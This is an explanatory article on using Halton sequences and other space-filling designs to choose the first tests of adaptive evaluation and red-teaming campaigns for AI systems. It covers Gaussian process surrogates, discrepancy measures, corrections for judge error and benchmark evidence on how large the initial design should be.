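# Space-filling initial designs, such as Halton sequences, for seeding adaptive red-teaming and evaluation of AI systems

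## What is an initial design, and what would one be for testing an AI system?

Developers and outside auditors test AI systems in two main ways. An evaluation measures how well or how safely a system behaves over a range of inputs, and red-teaming is the search for inputs that make it behave badly. In both cases, testers choose inputs, run the system on them and score the results, but there are far more possible inputs than anyone can pay to test.

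An initial design is the set of inputs that a tester fixes before seeing any results. These inputs are called seeds. They begin a campaign, which is a series of tests of one AI system, the target system, under a fixed budget. In an adaptive campaign, the tester uses earlier results to choose later tests, for instance by trying more inputs near one that the system handled badly. The tester has to choose the first tests some other way, because there are no results yet.

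For decades, engineers have had to choose which points to test first in surrogate-based optimisation, the search for a system's best setting when each trial is slow or expensive. One standard method is a space-filling design, which spreads the first points so that no large part of the input space goes untested. A Halton sequence produces such a design by using a fixed rule to place points evenly, one after another.

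Suppose a company tests a driving system in a simulator. In every test a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of the car, and the tester controls two parameters: the height of the sun, u, and the distance at which the pedestrian appears, v. Each parameter is scaled from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest, so each possible test is a point x = (u, v) in the unit square. The company can run 100 tests. A score function f measures how badly the car behaves at each point, from 0 for a stop with room to spare to 1 for a collision at full speed, and a score of 0.7 or more counts as a failure. Nobody knows f in advance. The failure region, which is the set of all points that count as failures, might be a single patch or several separate ones, such as one where low sun blinds the camera and another where a shadow hides the pedestrian.

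This invented campaign resembles a real one. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous aircraft. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a failure whenever the network did not detect the runway.

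### The two phases

Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, sets out the usual procedure for expensive trials. For the driving system it would run as follows:

1. Choose an initial design of n₀ points in the square and test all of them.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of every untested point from the scores so far.
3. Compute an acquisition function, a rule that turns those predictions into a value for each possible next test, and find the point where it is highest.
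4. Run the real test there.
5. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate model and return to step 3, until all 100 tests are gone.

Step 1 is the first phase, and the remaining steps are the second. The method saves simulator runs in step 3, where the computer can compare thousands of candidate points on the surrogate model instead.

Choosing n₀, the number of initial points, involves a trade-off. According to *mlr3mbo* (Becker, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software package for this kind of optimisation, too few or badly placed initial points can produce a degenerate surrogate model and poor proposals for the next test, while too many leave too little of the budget for adaptive tests. *Initial Design Strategies and their Effects on Sequential Model-Based Optimization* (Bossek, Doerr and Kerschke, 2020) lists uniform random points and Latin hypercubes (random points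 that cover each parameter's range evenly) as the routine ways to arrange the initial points, with Halton and Sobol' sequences less common.

A campaign can do without an initial design. Moss and colleagues, for example, start their algorithm with no data. Before any results come in, a standard surrogate model gives every point the same prediction and the same uncertainty, so it gives no reason to prefer one point to another. Their algorithm chooses by using a model of which approaches are common in real flight, and its first exploratory test is the most common one. A tester without such a model needs another way to choose, and an initial design sets the first n₀ tests together.

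### How the surrogate model chooses a test

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown scores as random quantities with a joint normal distribution in which nearby points are strongly correlated. A function k, the kernel, sets the covariance between the scores at two points a and b. One common choice, the squared exponential kernel, is

k(a, b) = α² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ℓ²)

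where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the points, α² is the variance of the scores before any test, and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which the model treats scores as related. After n tests, the prediction for an untested point x is a normal distribution with mean μₙ(x) and variance σₙ²(x):

μₙ(x) = m + k(x, X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ (y − m)

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + s²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

Here X is the list of tested points, y is the list of their scores, and m is the average score the tester expects beforehand. The row k(x, X) holds the covariances between x and each tested point, k(X, x) is the same list as a column, and K is the n-by-n table of covariances among the tested points. s² is the variance of the noise in a single score, and I is the identity matrix, so s²I adds that variance to the diagonal of K. The predicted mean starts at m and moves towards the scores of nearby tests. The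 predicted variance starts at its value before any tests and shrinks near tested points.

The second formula, unlike the first, does not include the scores y, so for a given kernel, the uncertainty left after a set of tests depends only on where the tests were. A tester can therefore compare how much uncertainty different initial designs would leave before running any of them. This is the main formal argument for spreading the points. *Adjusted Expected Improvement for Cumulative Regret Minimization in Noisy Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses it to justify a starting grid. The uncertainty at a point tends to grow with its distance from the nearest test, so a grid limits the uncertainty everywhere. In the driving campaign, a grid of 5 by 5 tests puts every point of the square within about 0.14 of a test. The same spacing over ten parameters would take nearly ten million tests. The argument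 also assumes the kernel is known, but testers normally estimate ℓ from the results, and a design that removes much uncertainty under one length-scale may remove little under a shorter one.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. If f⁺ is the highest score so far, that is, the worst behaviour yet seen, a new test at x improves on it by f(x) − f⁺ or, if the new score is lower, by nothing. The expected value of that improvement has a closed form:

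EI(x) = (μₙ(x) − f⁺) Φ(z) + σₙ(x) φ(z), with z = (μₙ(x) − f⁺) / σₙ(x)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. The value rises with the predicted score and also with the uncertainty, so the rule divides its attention between points that look bad and points about which little is known.

The first results can strongly affect where the search goes next. Suppose the tester expects an average score of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a length-scale of 0.2, ignores noise, and places the first test at the centre of the square. If the car does badly there and scores 0.5, expected improvement is 0.027 at a distance of 0.1 from the centre and 0.018 at a distance of 0.5, so the nearer of these two points is the better next test. If the car does well and scores 0.1, the values are 0.050 and 0.209, and the next test is placed far away.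 One early near miss is therefore enough to keep the search near the first point. A single result has much less influence when the tester already has results from twenty spread-out points.

### What the parts are in a test campaign

Terms from optimisation fit AI systems imperfectly, and they fit language models less well than simulators. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a tool for auditing language models, illustrates current practice. A tester supplies written scenarios, an "auditor" model acts each one out in conversation with the target system, and a third model judges the transcript. The tool grew out of work at Anthropic, whose *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the collection. Petri's documentation calls each scenario a "seed", meaning the starting instruction for one test, whether that test comes early or late in a campaign.

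| | Runway detector | Language-model audit with Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Approach angle and distance to the runway | A written scenario, which grows into a conversation of up to 30 turns |
| Score | Runway found or missed | 1 to 10 on each of up to 38 dimensions |
| Failure threshold | A miss | The tester's choice |
| Cost of one test | One simulated image and one run of the detector | One conversation and its grading by a strong model |
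| Main source of error | Differences between simulator and reality | Mistakes by the judge, and chance variation between conversations |

Budgets are small because evaluations are slow and expensive (see the cost row). Meridian Labs says a full run of Petri's 170 or more built-in scenarios takes a few hours and has a "non-trivial" cost. Evaluating several models on several large benchmarks can cost thousands of dollars and take days of computing, according to *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind paper by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026). *ProEval* treats the evaluation of generative models as surrogate modelling in this sense, with a score function, a threshold and noisy observations.

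Judge error fits the formulas least well, because s² stands for noise that is independent from test to test and equally large everywhere. If a model judge consistently misgrades one kind of answer, the surrogate model will learn that error as if it were the target system's behavior.

Judge error also distorts the overall count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by its sensitivity q₁ and its specificity q₀. They work with the share of correct answers, but the algebra is the same for failures: q₁ is then the chance that the judge flags a true failure, and q₀ the chance that it passes a harmless response. If the true failure rate is θ, the expected share of flagged responses is

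p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) θ + (1 − q₀)

Suppose 2% of responses are failures, and the judge catches 90% of failures and passes 95% of harmless responses. It will flag 6.7% of responses, more than three times the true rate, and most of the flags will be false alarms. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction, θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), which requires measuring q₀ and q₁ against human labels. In one of the paper's examples, with a fairly poor judge (q₀ = 0.7, q₁ = 0.9) and a flagged share of 30%, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled examples, twice the whole budget of the driving campaign. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the corrected estimates can become unstable with small sets of labels. Labels that do not match the tested responses can also introduce bias.

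### Three goals, three kinds of first test

Expected improvement searches for the single highest score, which suits only some campaigns. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification, which is finding any one input that makes the system fail, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure in use. Red-teamers of language models often want a variety of failures instead, and *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as finding as many diverse failures as possible within a limit on queries.

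A tester who needs to find one failure quickly should start where failure seems most likely, though even coverage helps if that guess is wrong. Coverage matters more for finding many kinds of failure, because once the adaptive phase has found something to pursue, it may never reach parts of the square that are far from every early test. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) identifies this as the drawback of falsification methods, which tend to converge on a single failure.

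Estimating a failure rate also requires the distribution p(x) of inputs in real use, because the failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from p falls in the failure region. Evenly spread tests estimate the share of the square that fails, which matches the failure rate only if all conditions are equally common on the road. If drivers meet a high sun more often than a low one, the tester has to draw the points from p or weight the results by p.

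Moss and colleagues measured how much these goals conflict on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions and 90 tests per run. A rule that only explored uncertain areas found failures in 4% of its tests, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by about 4%. A rule that sampled inside predicted failure regions found failures in 71% of its tests, and its estimate was off by 22%. A rule that only refined the boundaries of known failures gave the worst estimate, off by 94%, because without exploration it is liable to focus on a single region. Sharing the tests among all three rules produced failures in 30% of tests and an error of under 4%. The exact figures are weak evidence because they come from one toy problem with five repeats, but the runway detector shows the same gap between the share of tests that fail and the probability of failure on a real system. The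 combined method produced 571 failures in 999 tests of the detector, while the estimated probability of failure in use was 0.0058. Treating the share of failed tests as the failure rate in use would therefore overstate it about a hundredfold.

### Two assumptions

Starting with evenly spread points relies on two assumptions about the target system. The first is smoothness, meaning that nearby inputs get similar scores. Without it, a test result gives no information about the inputs around it, and 25 tests spread over the square tell us about only those 25 points. Frazier lists a continuous objective among the usual conditions for Bayesian optimization, and adds that most successful applications have no more than about 20 parameters. Pass-or-fail results break continuity at the edge of the failure region, where the score jumps. Moss and colleagues chose a rougher kernel than the squared exponential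 to allow for more variation between neighbours. It is plausible that the driving system is smooth over most of the square. Whether a language model is smooth depends on what "nearby" means for two pieces of text, and on whether changing one word can turn a refusal into compliance.

The other assumption is that no part of the space is known in advance to be more promising than the rest. Villagrán Prieto and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization*, observe that a uniform start assumes this, and they tested an alternative. When tuning machine-learning models, they began the search near software libraries' default settings, on the theory that experts had chosen those defaults well. Across three optimisation packages, three types of model and five datasets, this informed start had no statistically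 significant advantage over a random one. Clustering the starting points tightly around the defaults helped in the first few trials, but the lead then disappeared.

That result favours starting without prior knowledge, but library defaults are a weak kind of knowledge, chosen to work tolerably on everything, and past test results on similar systems are a stronger kind. In the scores of five language models, Huang and colleagues found strong correlations between different benchmark questions, some positive and some negative, so a model's result on one question helps to predict its result on another. The patterns they display come from questions at the two extremes of a ranking by covariance, which makes the correlations look stronger than they are overall. Still, a surrogate model that they trained on other models' results needed 8 to 65 times fewer tests than competing methods to estimate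 a score to within one percentage point. Where such records exist, the assumption of no prior structure is probably false for language models. It is easier to defend for a new driving system in a new simulator, where no comparable results exist.

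## How is a Halton sequence built, and how is evenness measured?

A Halton sequence converts each test's serial number into its settings. The rule uses no random numbers or earlier results, so a tester can calculate the hundredth point without calculating the first ninety-nine. *On the efficiency of certain quasi-random sequences of points* (Halton, 1960) introduced the sequence for estimating integrals over many variables.

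### Reversing the digits

Write a whole number i in base b, with units digit a₁, next digit a₂ and so on, so that i = a₁ + a₂b + a₃b² + … The radical inverse of i puts the same digits after the point, in reverse order:

φ_b(i) = a₁/b + a₂/b² + a₃/b³ + …

In base 2, for instance, the number 6 is 110. Reversing the digits gives 0.011, which is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. A Halton sequence uses a different base for each parameter, and no two bases may share a factor. The usual choice is the first primes: 2 and 3 for two parameters, then 5, 7, 11 and so on. The first six tests of the driving system would be:

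| Test i | i in base 2 | Height of the sun, u | i in base 3 | Pedestrian's distance, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 11 | 3/4 | 10 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 100 | 1/8 | 11 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 101 | 5/8 | 12 | 7/9 |
| 6 | 110 | 3/8 | 20 | 2/9 |

Some versions start from i = 0, which gives the corner (0, 0). Owen (2017), in *A randomized Halton algorithm in R*, notes that this point causes trouble when the user converts the coordinates to normally distributed values, because zero becomes negative infinity. In the driving campaign, the point would simply be a test with the lowest sun and the nearest pedestrian.

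### Stopping early and carrying on

The units digit of i in each base determines roughly where a test goes. In base 2, u is below 1/2 when i is even and at least 1/2 when i is odd. In base 3, the remainder when i is divided by 3 determines which third of the range v falls in. Any six consecutive whole numbers include every combination of the two remainders once, so if we halve the range of u and cut the range of v into thirds, any six consecutive tests land one in each of the six resulting cells. The table shows this for the first six.

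Further digits do the same for smaller cells. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (Owen, 2026) gives the example of a grid of 72 cells, each 1/8 wide and 1/9 high. Any 72 consecutive points put one point in each cell. A cell of width 1/2^m and height 1/3^l receives one test in every 2^m × 3^l, at regular intervals, so its count differs from its fair share by at most one wherever the campaign stops. A run of 100 tests divides into 72 that fill the 72-cell grid, 24 that fill a coarser grid of 8 by 3, and 4 that fall one in each quarter of the sun's range.

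A Latin hypercube lacks this property. As *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (Deng, Kang and Lin, 2025) describes, the tester builds one by cutting the range of every parameter into n equal intervals and pairing the intervals at random, so that each interval of each parameter holds exactly one test. The tester must therefore choose n in advance. If the tester plans 20 tests and the simulator breaks down after 12, 8 of the 20 intervals of each parameter stay empty, and those 8 may happen to lie side by side. Extending the design to 30 tests can also fail, because two of the first 20 may already share a thirtieth of a parameter's range. By contrast, the first 12 Halton points fill a 4-by-3 grid with one test per cell, and the tester can go beyond 20 tests by continuing the sequence from point 21.

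This matters for an initial design because the tester may not know how long it should be. *Incremental space-filling design based on coverings and spacings* (Nogales Gómez, Pronzato and Rendas, 2021) notes that if the points come in a suitable order, the tester can stop as soon as the surrogate model seems good enough and move on to the next phase. The tester can also add a parameter to a Halton sequence later by using the next prime, which leaves the existing coordinates unchanged. This helps less once tests have been run, because if the new parameter is rain, for example, all the earlier tests were run without it.

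### Discrepancy and dispersion

Researchers measure evenness in several ways, and a design can do well on one measure and badly on another. Discrepancy compares the share of points in a box with the box's share of the volume. The most common version, star discrepancy, considers only boxes with one corner at the origin:

D*ₙ = the largest value, over all a, of | (share of the n points in the box from 0 to a) − (volume of that box) |

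All six tests in the table have u at most 3/4 and v at most 7/9. The box with those sides contains every test but has a volume of only 7/12, so the gap is 5/12, or about 0.42. No other box with a corner at the origin has a larger gap, so this is the star discrepancy. The six tests still leave the high-sun and far-pedestrian edges of the square empty. Allowing boxes anywhere in the space raises the value by a factor of at most 2^d, where d is the number of parameters.

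Dispersion is the volume of the largest axis-parallel box that contains no point, in the definition of Aistleitner, Hinrichs and Rudolf (2015), in *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set*. For the six tests it is 1/3. One such box runs from 1/4 to 1 in u and from 1/3 to 7/9 in v. (Some authors use the same word for the covering radius, which is the greatest distance from any place in the space to its nearest point.)

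Dispersion is the more direct measure for finding failures. If the failure region contains a box larger than the dispersion, at least one test must land in that region, however rough the score function is. This guarantee is of little use for a thin diagonal failure region, which can have a large area but contain no large box. Dispersion also has a lower limit, because if the square is divided into n + 1 equal strips, n tests must leave at least one strip empty. A hundred tests therefore always miss some box of almost 1% of the square, wherever they are placed.

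The discrepancy of an empty box equals its volume, so the discrepancy over all boxes is never smaller than the dispersion. The discrepancy can be much larger. For example, running every test in the left half of the square twice would leave the dispersion unchanged, but the left half would then hold two-thirds of the tests.

The table below compares how the measures shrink as n grows, leaving out constant factors.

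| | Random points | Halton sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Star discrepancy | 1/√n | (log n)^d / n |
| Volume of the largest empty cube | (log n) / n | 1/n |
| Distance between the closest two points | n^(−2/d) | Below n^(−1/d) by at least a logarithmic factor, for infinitely many n |

*Quasi-Monte Carlo Beyond Hardy-Krause II* (2026) gives the discrepancy of random points in two dimensions and notes that a square grid does no better. Whole rows of grid points line up, so in a 5 by 5 grid a strip with almost no area can hold a fifth of the tests. The figures for gaps and close pairs among random points follow from Suzuki (2026), *Separation properties of scrambled digital nets and related random point sets*. Those for Halton points come from Goda, Hofer and Suzuki (2025), *Disproving the quasi-uniformity of the Halton sequences and of some Halton-type sequences*. Halton points leave gaps of the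 smallest possible order, but some pairs lie closer together than necessary, so a long campaign will use a few tests on near-repeats.

The logarithms in the Halton rate come from dividing an arbitrary box into cells of the kind described above to count its points. Each cell's count is off by less than one, and the number of cells needed grows like (log n)^d. With two parameters and all constants set to one, (log n)²/n falls below 1/√n only at about 5,500 points. With ten parameters, (log n)¹⁰/n falls below it only at about 10³⁹ points.

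Those figures are upper bounds, so they don't rule out Halton points for real test budgets. Owen's review calls them unrealistically pessimistic and says that errors of that size never appear in applications. Faure and Lemieux, in *Generalized Halton Sequences in 2008*, report that Atanassov proved in 2004 that the leading constant is smaller than the earlier one by a factor of d!, which for ten parameters reduces it from about 790,000 to 0.22. They add that the remaining terms of the bound may still dominate for any reasonable number of points. Neither version of the bound helps a tester predict how even the first 100 points will be.

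Wengiel (2026), in *Low Moments, Small Balls and Star Discrepancy*, disproved a decades-old conjecture that no construction could have a lower order of discrepancy than the classical ones. The disproof uses point sets in three or more dimensions, and infinite sequences in two or more, whose discrepancy is smaller by a factor of (log n)^(1/16). That factor is about 1.1 at 100 points, so the result has no practical bearing on a test campaign. The best possible order is still unknown. The Halton sequence's rate cannot be improved, because Levin proved a matching lower bound, as Goda and colleagues report.

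Dispersion bounds also depend heavily on the number of parameters. *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points* (2009) analyzes the Hammersley set, a close relative of the Halton sequence. It uses i/n for one coordinate and radical inverses for the others, so the tester must fix n in advance. With two parameters, its largest empty box has an area smaller than 4/n, or 4% of the square after 100 tests. The same reasoning gives a bound of 24/n for the ordinary Halton sequence in bases 2 and 3. With ten parameters, the bound for the Hammersley set is about 10¹¹/n, which is uninformative for fewer than about a hundred billion tests.

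### What evenness does for an average

Discrepancy became the standard measure because of the Koksma–Hlawka inequality, which bounds the error when a tester uses the average score over n tests to estimate the average over the whole space:

| (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) − ∫ f(x) dx | ≤ D*ₙ × V(f)

The first factor depends only on the design and the second only on the score function. V(f) is the variation of f in the sense of Hardy and Krause. With one parameter, it is the total amount by which f rises and falls across the range. With two parameters and a smooth f, it is

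V(f) = ∬ |∂²f/∂u∂v| du dv + ∫ |∂f/∂u (u, 1)| du + ∫ |∂f/∂v (1, v)| dv

Suppose the car's score is f(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v), so the car behaves worst with a low sun and a near pedestrian. The true average is 0.25, and V(f) is 1. The six tests in the table average 0.310, an error of 0.06, while the upper bound from the inequality is 0.42. The bound is loose here because it must hold for every function with the same variation. It is also hard to use as an error bar in practice, because V(f) is usually harder to compute than the average.

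The inequality requires V(f) to be finite, which excludes most pass-or-fail scores. Suppose the car fails whenever u + v is less than 1, and divide the square into k by k small squares. Each small square along the diagonal boundary adds 1 to the variation, so the total is at least k and grows without limit as k increases. The variation stays finite only if the edges of the failure region are parallel to the axes. For any other shape, the inequality gives no bound, although the average pass-or-fail score may still be accurate.

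For a surrogate model, a small covering radius matters more than a small discrepancy. This follows from a theorem that Deng and colleagues cite for Gaussian process predictions without noise. Under certain conditions, the largest error anywhere in the space is at most the product of a constant, a power of the covering radius, and a measure of how rough the function is. Two tests that almost coincide can also make the computation unstable, because they produce nearly identical rows in the covariance table K, which the formulas invert.

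### Latin hypercube, Sobol' and maximin designs

A Latin hypercube spreads points evenly along each parameter but combines the parameters' values at random. In a seven-run, three-input example from Deng and colleagues, every input is perfectly spread, yet two of the inputs rise together, so most of the tests gather along a diagonal. Suzuki's results show that the problem is general. With two or more parameters, the largest gaps and the distances between the closest points in a random Latin hypercube are of the same order of size as those for purely random points. Designers can improve on this by searching among Latin hypercubes for one with low correlations or well-separated points.

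Sobol' sequences spread points evenly across boxes of many shapes at once. They use base 2 for every parameter and mix the digits differently for each. With two parameters, every cell of area 1/32 contains exactly one of the first 32 points. These cells come in six shapes, from long strips (1 by 1/32 or 1/32 by 1) to near-squares (1/4 by 1/8 or 1/8 by 1/4), and there are 192 in all. As parameters are added, the guarantee holds only for larger boxes. The best sample sizes are powers of 2. Owen warns that an average estimated from 1,000 points can be much less accurate than one from 1,024, and less accurate even than one from 512. A tester with money for 100 tests would do better with an initial design of 32 or 64 points than with one of 50.

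A maximin design maximises the distance between the two closest tests. In a square, it puts four tests at the four corners. Such designs always put some tests on the boundary, which suits a tester who expects failures at extreme settings but wastes tests otherwise. Larger optimal designs also do not contain the smaller ones. Nogales Gómez and her co-authors illustrate this with the covering radius, for which the best single point is the centre of the square but the best pair does not include it.

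A tester can work around this by adding points one at a time, each as far as possible from those already chosen. In the ideal case, this keeps the covering radius within twice the smallest possible value. Nogales Gómez and colleagues compared several one-at-a-time methods with Halton and Sobol' sequences, and a method of their own that targets gaps directly always had the smallest covering radius in a cube. A Halton sequence is therefore not the best choice if gaps are the only concern, but it is far simpler to compute.

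### Many parameters

With eight parameters, the last two use bases 17 and 19. Every number from 1 to 16 has a single digit in both bases, so reversing the digits changes nothing, and the first 16 points in these two coordinates are

(1/17, 1/19), (2/17, 2/19), …, (16/17, 16/19)

When plotted on the seventh and eighth parameters, all 16 tests lie on one straight line through the origin. Each parameter is well spread on its own, but no test combines a low value of the seventh with a high value of the eighth. The box where the seventh is below 10/17 and the eighth is above 9/19 takes up 31% of the space and contains none of the tests. A set of 16 random tests would miss that box only about once in 375 attempts.

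The evenness argument still holds, but it takes 17 × 19 = 323 tests to put one in each cell of the corresponding grid, and the driving campaign has 100. *An improved Halton sequence for implementation in quasi-Monte Carlo methods* (2024) describes such badly distributed projections as a known fault that appears once the dimension is even moderately large and often makes the sequence perform worse than Sobol' points. Giving the smallest bases to the parameters most likely to matter is a partial remedy that requires no extra tests.

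The simplest repair is to skip the first points, commonly 20 or so, but this does little to remove the stripes. After 20 points are dropped, the first 13 of the next 16 points (21 to 36) lie on a line parallel to the old one, and the other 3 lie on another. In low dimensions, skipping does a Halton sequence little harm because its evenness holds for any run of consecutive points. Sobol' points are more sensitive to skipping because their blocks start at fixed places, and in some constructions dropping even one point can slow the rate at which errors shrink.

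Leaping means keeping only every L-th point, where L shares no factor with any of the bases. A leap of 2 would leave the upper half of the range empty in base 2, because every even number gives a u below 1/2. A popular choice is the prime 409. In bases 17 and 19, it replaces the single diagonal with two shallower bands, about half the height of the square apart, so low values of one parameter are now paired with both low and high values of the other. This is an improvement, but the result depends on the remainder when L is divided by each base, and a leap that separates one pair of parameters may line up another.

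Scrambling addresses the cause, which is that neighbouring numbers have neighbouring digits. Before reversing the digits, the tester relabels them with a permutation. If the permutation for base 17 sends 1, 2 and 3 to 9, 4 and 14, the first three values of the seventh parameter become 9/17, 4/17 and 14/17 instead of 1/17, 2/17 and 3/17. Relabelling only changes the order in which the sequence visits the cells, so each full block of tests still fills the grid and the discrepancy rate stays the same. But 16 points still cannot fill 323 cells. With random permutations, the first 16 points pair 16 different seventeenths with 16 different nineteenths in random order, much like a random Latin hypercube in those two parameters.

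Researchers have proposed many fixed permutations since the late 1970s. Faure and Lemieux compare several and publish their own for up to 360 dimensions. Owen's 2017 algorithm instead draws a new random permutation for every digit of every coordinate. Each point is then uniformly distributed over the cube, so the average score is an unbiased estimate. A tester can also repeat the design with fresh permutations and estimate the error from the spread of the averages, but five designs of 20 tests are less even together than one design of 100.

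In Owen's experiments, 100,000 of the scrambled points were still more than 100 times as efficient as random ones for averaging a smooth function of 50 parameters. For a function that jumps from 0 to 1, the advantage had almost disappeared by ten parameters. Both functions depended on a single sum over all the parameters, but the smooth one behaved almost like a sum of separate effects, which favours evenly spread points.

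More elaborate scrambling is not always better for a surrogate model. In nested scrambling, the permutation of each digit depends on the digits before it, which can reduce the error of an average but places some points very close together. With two parameters and n tests, Suzuki finds that the closest pair is typically at a distance of order n^(−3/4), compared with n^(−1/2) in an ideally spaced design. For 100 tests, these distances are about 0.03 and 0.1, leaving out constants. The result applies to both Halton sequences and Sobol' points. Many software packages instead scramble Sobol' points with random matrices, which takes less computation and avoids most of the problem.

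## How many tests should come before adaptation, and does their arrangement matter?

Published advice on the size of an initial design ranges from a single test to a third of the budget. Some rules set a fixed number of tests, some use a multiple of the number of parameters, d, and others use a share of the budget. They differ most when there are many parameters and few tests.

### Where the rules come from

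The best-known rule is ten tests per parameter. Chapman and colleagues used it in 1994 and Jones, Schonlau and Welch in 1998, but the evidence for it came a decade later, when Loeppky, Sacks and Welch published *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment* (2008). They studied how many simulator runs a Gaussian process needs to predict the simulator's output well. For a model of yeast cells with four inputs, the prediction error barely fell beyond 40 runs. They then drew artificial functions from Gaussian processes with 5 to 20 inputs and tried to predict each one from a spread-out sample.

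Ten runs per input were enough only for fairly smooth functions. Written in terms of length-scales, the measure of roughness that Loeppky and colleagues use is

τ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_d, with θⱼ = 1 / (2ℓⱼ²)

where ℓⱼ is the length-scale for input j as a fraction of its range. With 10d runs, the average error stayed within about 10% of the output's range for τ up to 10, but not for τ of 20 or more. If all inputs matter equally, τ = 10 means a length-scale of 0.32 with two inputs and 0.71 with ten. A score function of ten parameters would therefore have to change slowly across the whole range of every one.

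Extra runs may not help much with rough functions. For one output of a sea-ice model with 13 inputs, increasing the number of runs from 69 to 157 only reduced the largest error from 47% to 45% of the range. Inputs that have no effect need not count towards d. An ocean model with seven inputs needed only 36 runs for a good fit, because three inputs hardly mattered. Harari and colleagues call it naive to assume that the sample should grow in proportion to the number of inputs. They add that 10d runs tend to give poor accuracy when the simulator is complicated or has many inputs.

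The rule also has a different purpose from most adaptive campaigns. Loeppky and colleagues wanted accurate predictions everywhere, and they acknowledged that optimisation would involve other considerations. A tester looking for the driving system's worst behaviour doesn't need an accurate model of the conditions in which the car stops safely.

Optimisation software usually starts with far fewer tests. Bossek and colleagues note that the original version of SMAC, a program that tunes the settings of other programs, started from one random point. Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) report in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* that Meta's experimentation platform Ax starts with five tests by default (the centre of the space and four Sobol' points), however many parameters there are. Le Riche and Picheny (2021), in *Revisiting Bayesian Optimization in the light of the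 COCO benchmark*, surveyed other packages and recent textbooks and found that most recommend 4 to 10 points, while an older textbook recommended a third of the budget.

Le Riche and Picheny also saw a danger in using a fixed number of initial tests. A Gaussian process with a separate length-scale for each parameter has d + 2 unknown constants, so with ten parameters, one would have to estimate twelve constants from five tests. SMAC has since moved away from starting with a single point. When Becker and colleagues compared current packages, both SMAC3 versions they tested started with larger designs than the other packages.

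### Small designs on standard test functions

Much of the evidence on how large the initial design should be comes from a standard set of 24 artificial functions with known optima. Some are smooth bowls, some are narrow valleys, and others have many local optima. All are noise-free, unlike most tests of AI systems.

*The Impact of Initial Designs on the Performance of MATSuMoTo* (Brockhoff, Bischl and Wagner, 2015) compared three sizes of initial Latin hypercube for an optimiser allowed 50d tests, where d is the number of parameters. The designs had 2(d + 1), 4(d + 1) or 20(d + 1) points, which with five parameters is 12, 24 or 120 of 250 tests. The smallest did best overall. On one group of functions with many local optima, the largest overtook the others after 30d to 40d tests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

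Le Riche and Picheny found much the same with a Gaussian process and a budget of 30d tests, where d is the number of parameters. Their initial designs had d + 4, 7.5d or 20d points, which with five parameters is 9, 38 or 100 of 150 tests. The largest design did worst in every group of functions. The smallest did much better early on, but the medium one had nearly caught up by the end and was slightly ahead on functions with many optima and little overall structure.

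A larger set of initial tests helped on two functions in particular. Both contain funnels, which are broad basins that a search has to find before it can descend to the optimum. In one function, a funnel covering about 70% of the space leads to a local optimum, so a search with few initial tests can easily settle on the wrong optimum.

Bossek and colleagues varied size and arrangement together in a much larger experiment. They tested the 24 functions in 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 dimensions with budgets of 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tests, making 720 problems. On each problem they tried 40 strategies, which combined ten sizes of initial design, from 10% to 100% of the budget in steps of 10%, with four arrangements: uniform random points, a Latin hypercube, Sobol' points and Halton points. They chose any remaining tests using expected improvement on a Gaussian process. They scored each strategy by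 the gap between the best value it found and the true optimum, taking the median over repeated runs.

Of the 576,000 planned runs, 555,598 finished. The Gaussian process software tended to fail when tests lay very close together, mostly at budgets of 256 and 512. At budgets up to 128, at least 99.8% of runs finished, so the unfinished runs hardly affect what the experiment implies for a campaign of 100 tests.

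Small initial designs did best here too. At every dimension and budget, the gap to the optimum usually widened as the initial design's share of the budget grew. Using 10% of the budget for Halton points gave the best median performance of the 40 strategies. However, every strategy was best on at least one problem, and Bossek and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting which would win.

The benefit of a small initial design was clearest on the first 14 functions, most of which have a single optimum or treat each parameter separately. On eight of the other ten, which have many local optima, the initial share made little difference because an adaptive test helped hardly more than another spread-out one. If separate clusters of failures give a score function a similar shape, a large initial design would do little harm, but only because the adaptive tests it replaced would not have helped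 much.

Bossek and colleagues also asked whether it is better to spend the budget on one long run or to split it among shorter runs, each with a new initial design. They compared the median result of one long run with the median for the better of two half-length runs and for the best of four quarter-length runs. One long run was usually better, but there were exceptions. For one function, the best of four 128-test runs typically came about twice as close to the optimum as a single 512-test run, although this estimate rests on few runs. A tester who restarts with an ordinary Halton sequence has to scramble it afresh or continue from where it stopped, because starting again from the first point would repeat the same tests.

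### How much of the Halton designs' lead was luck?

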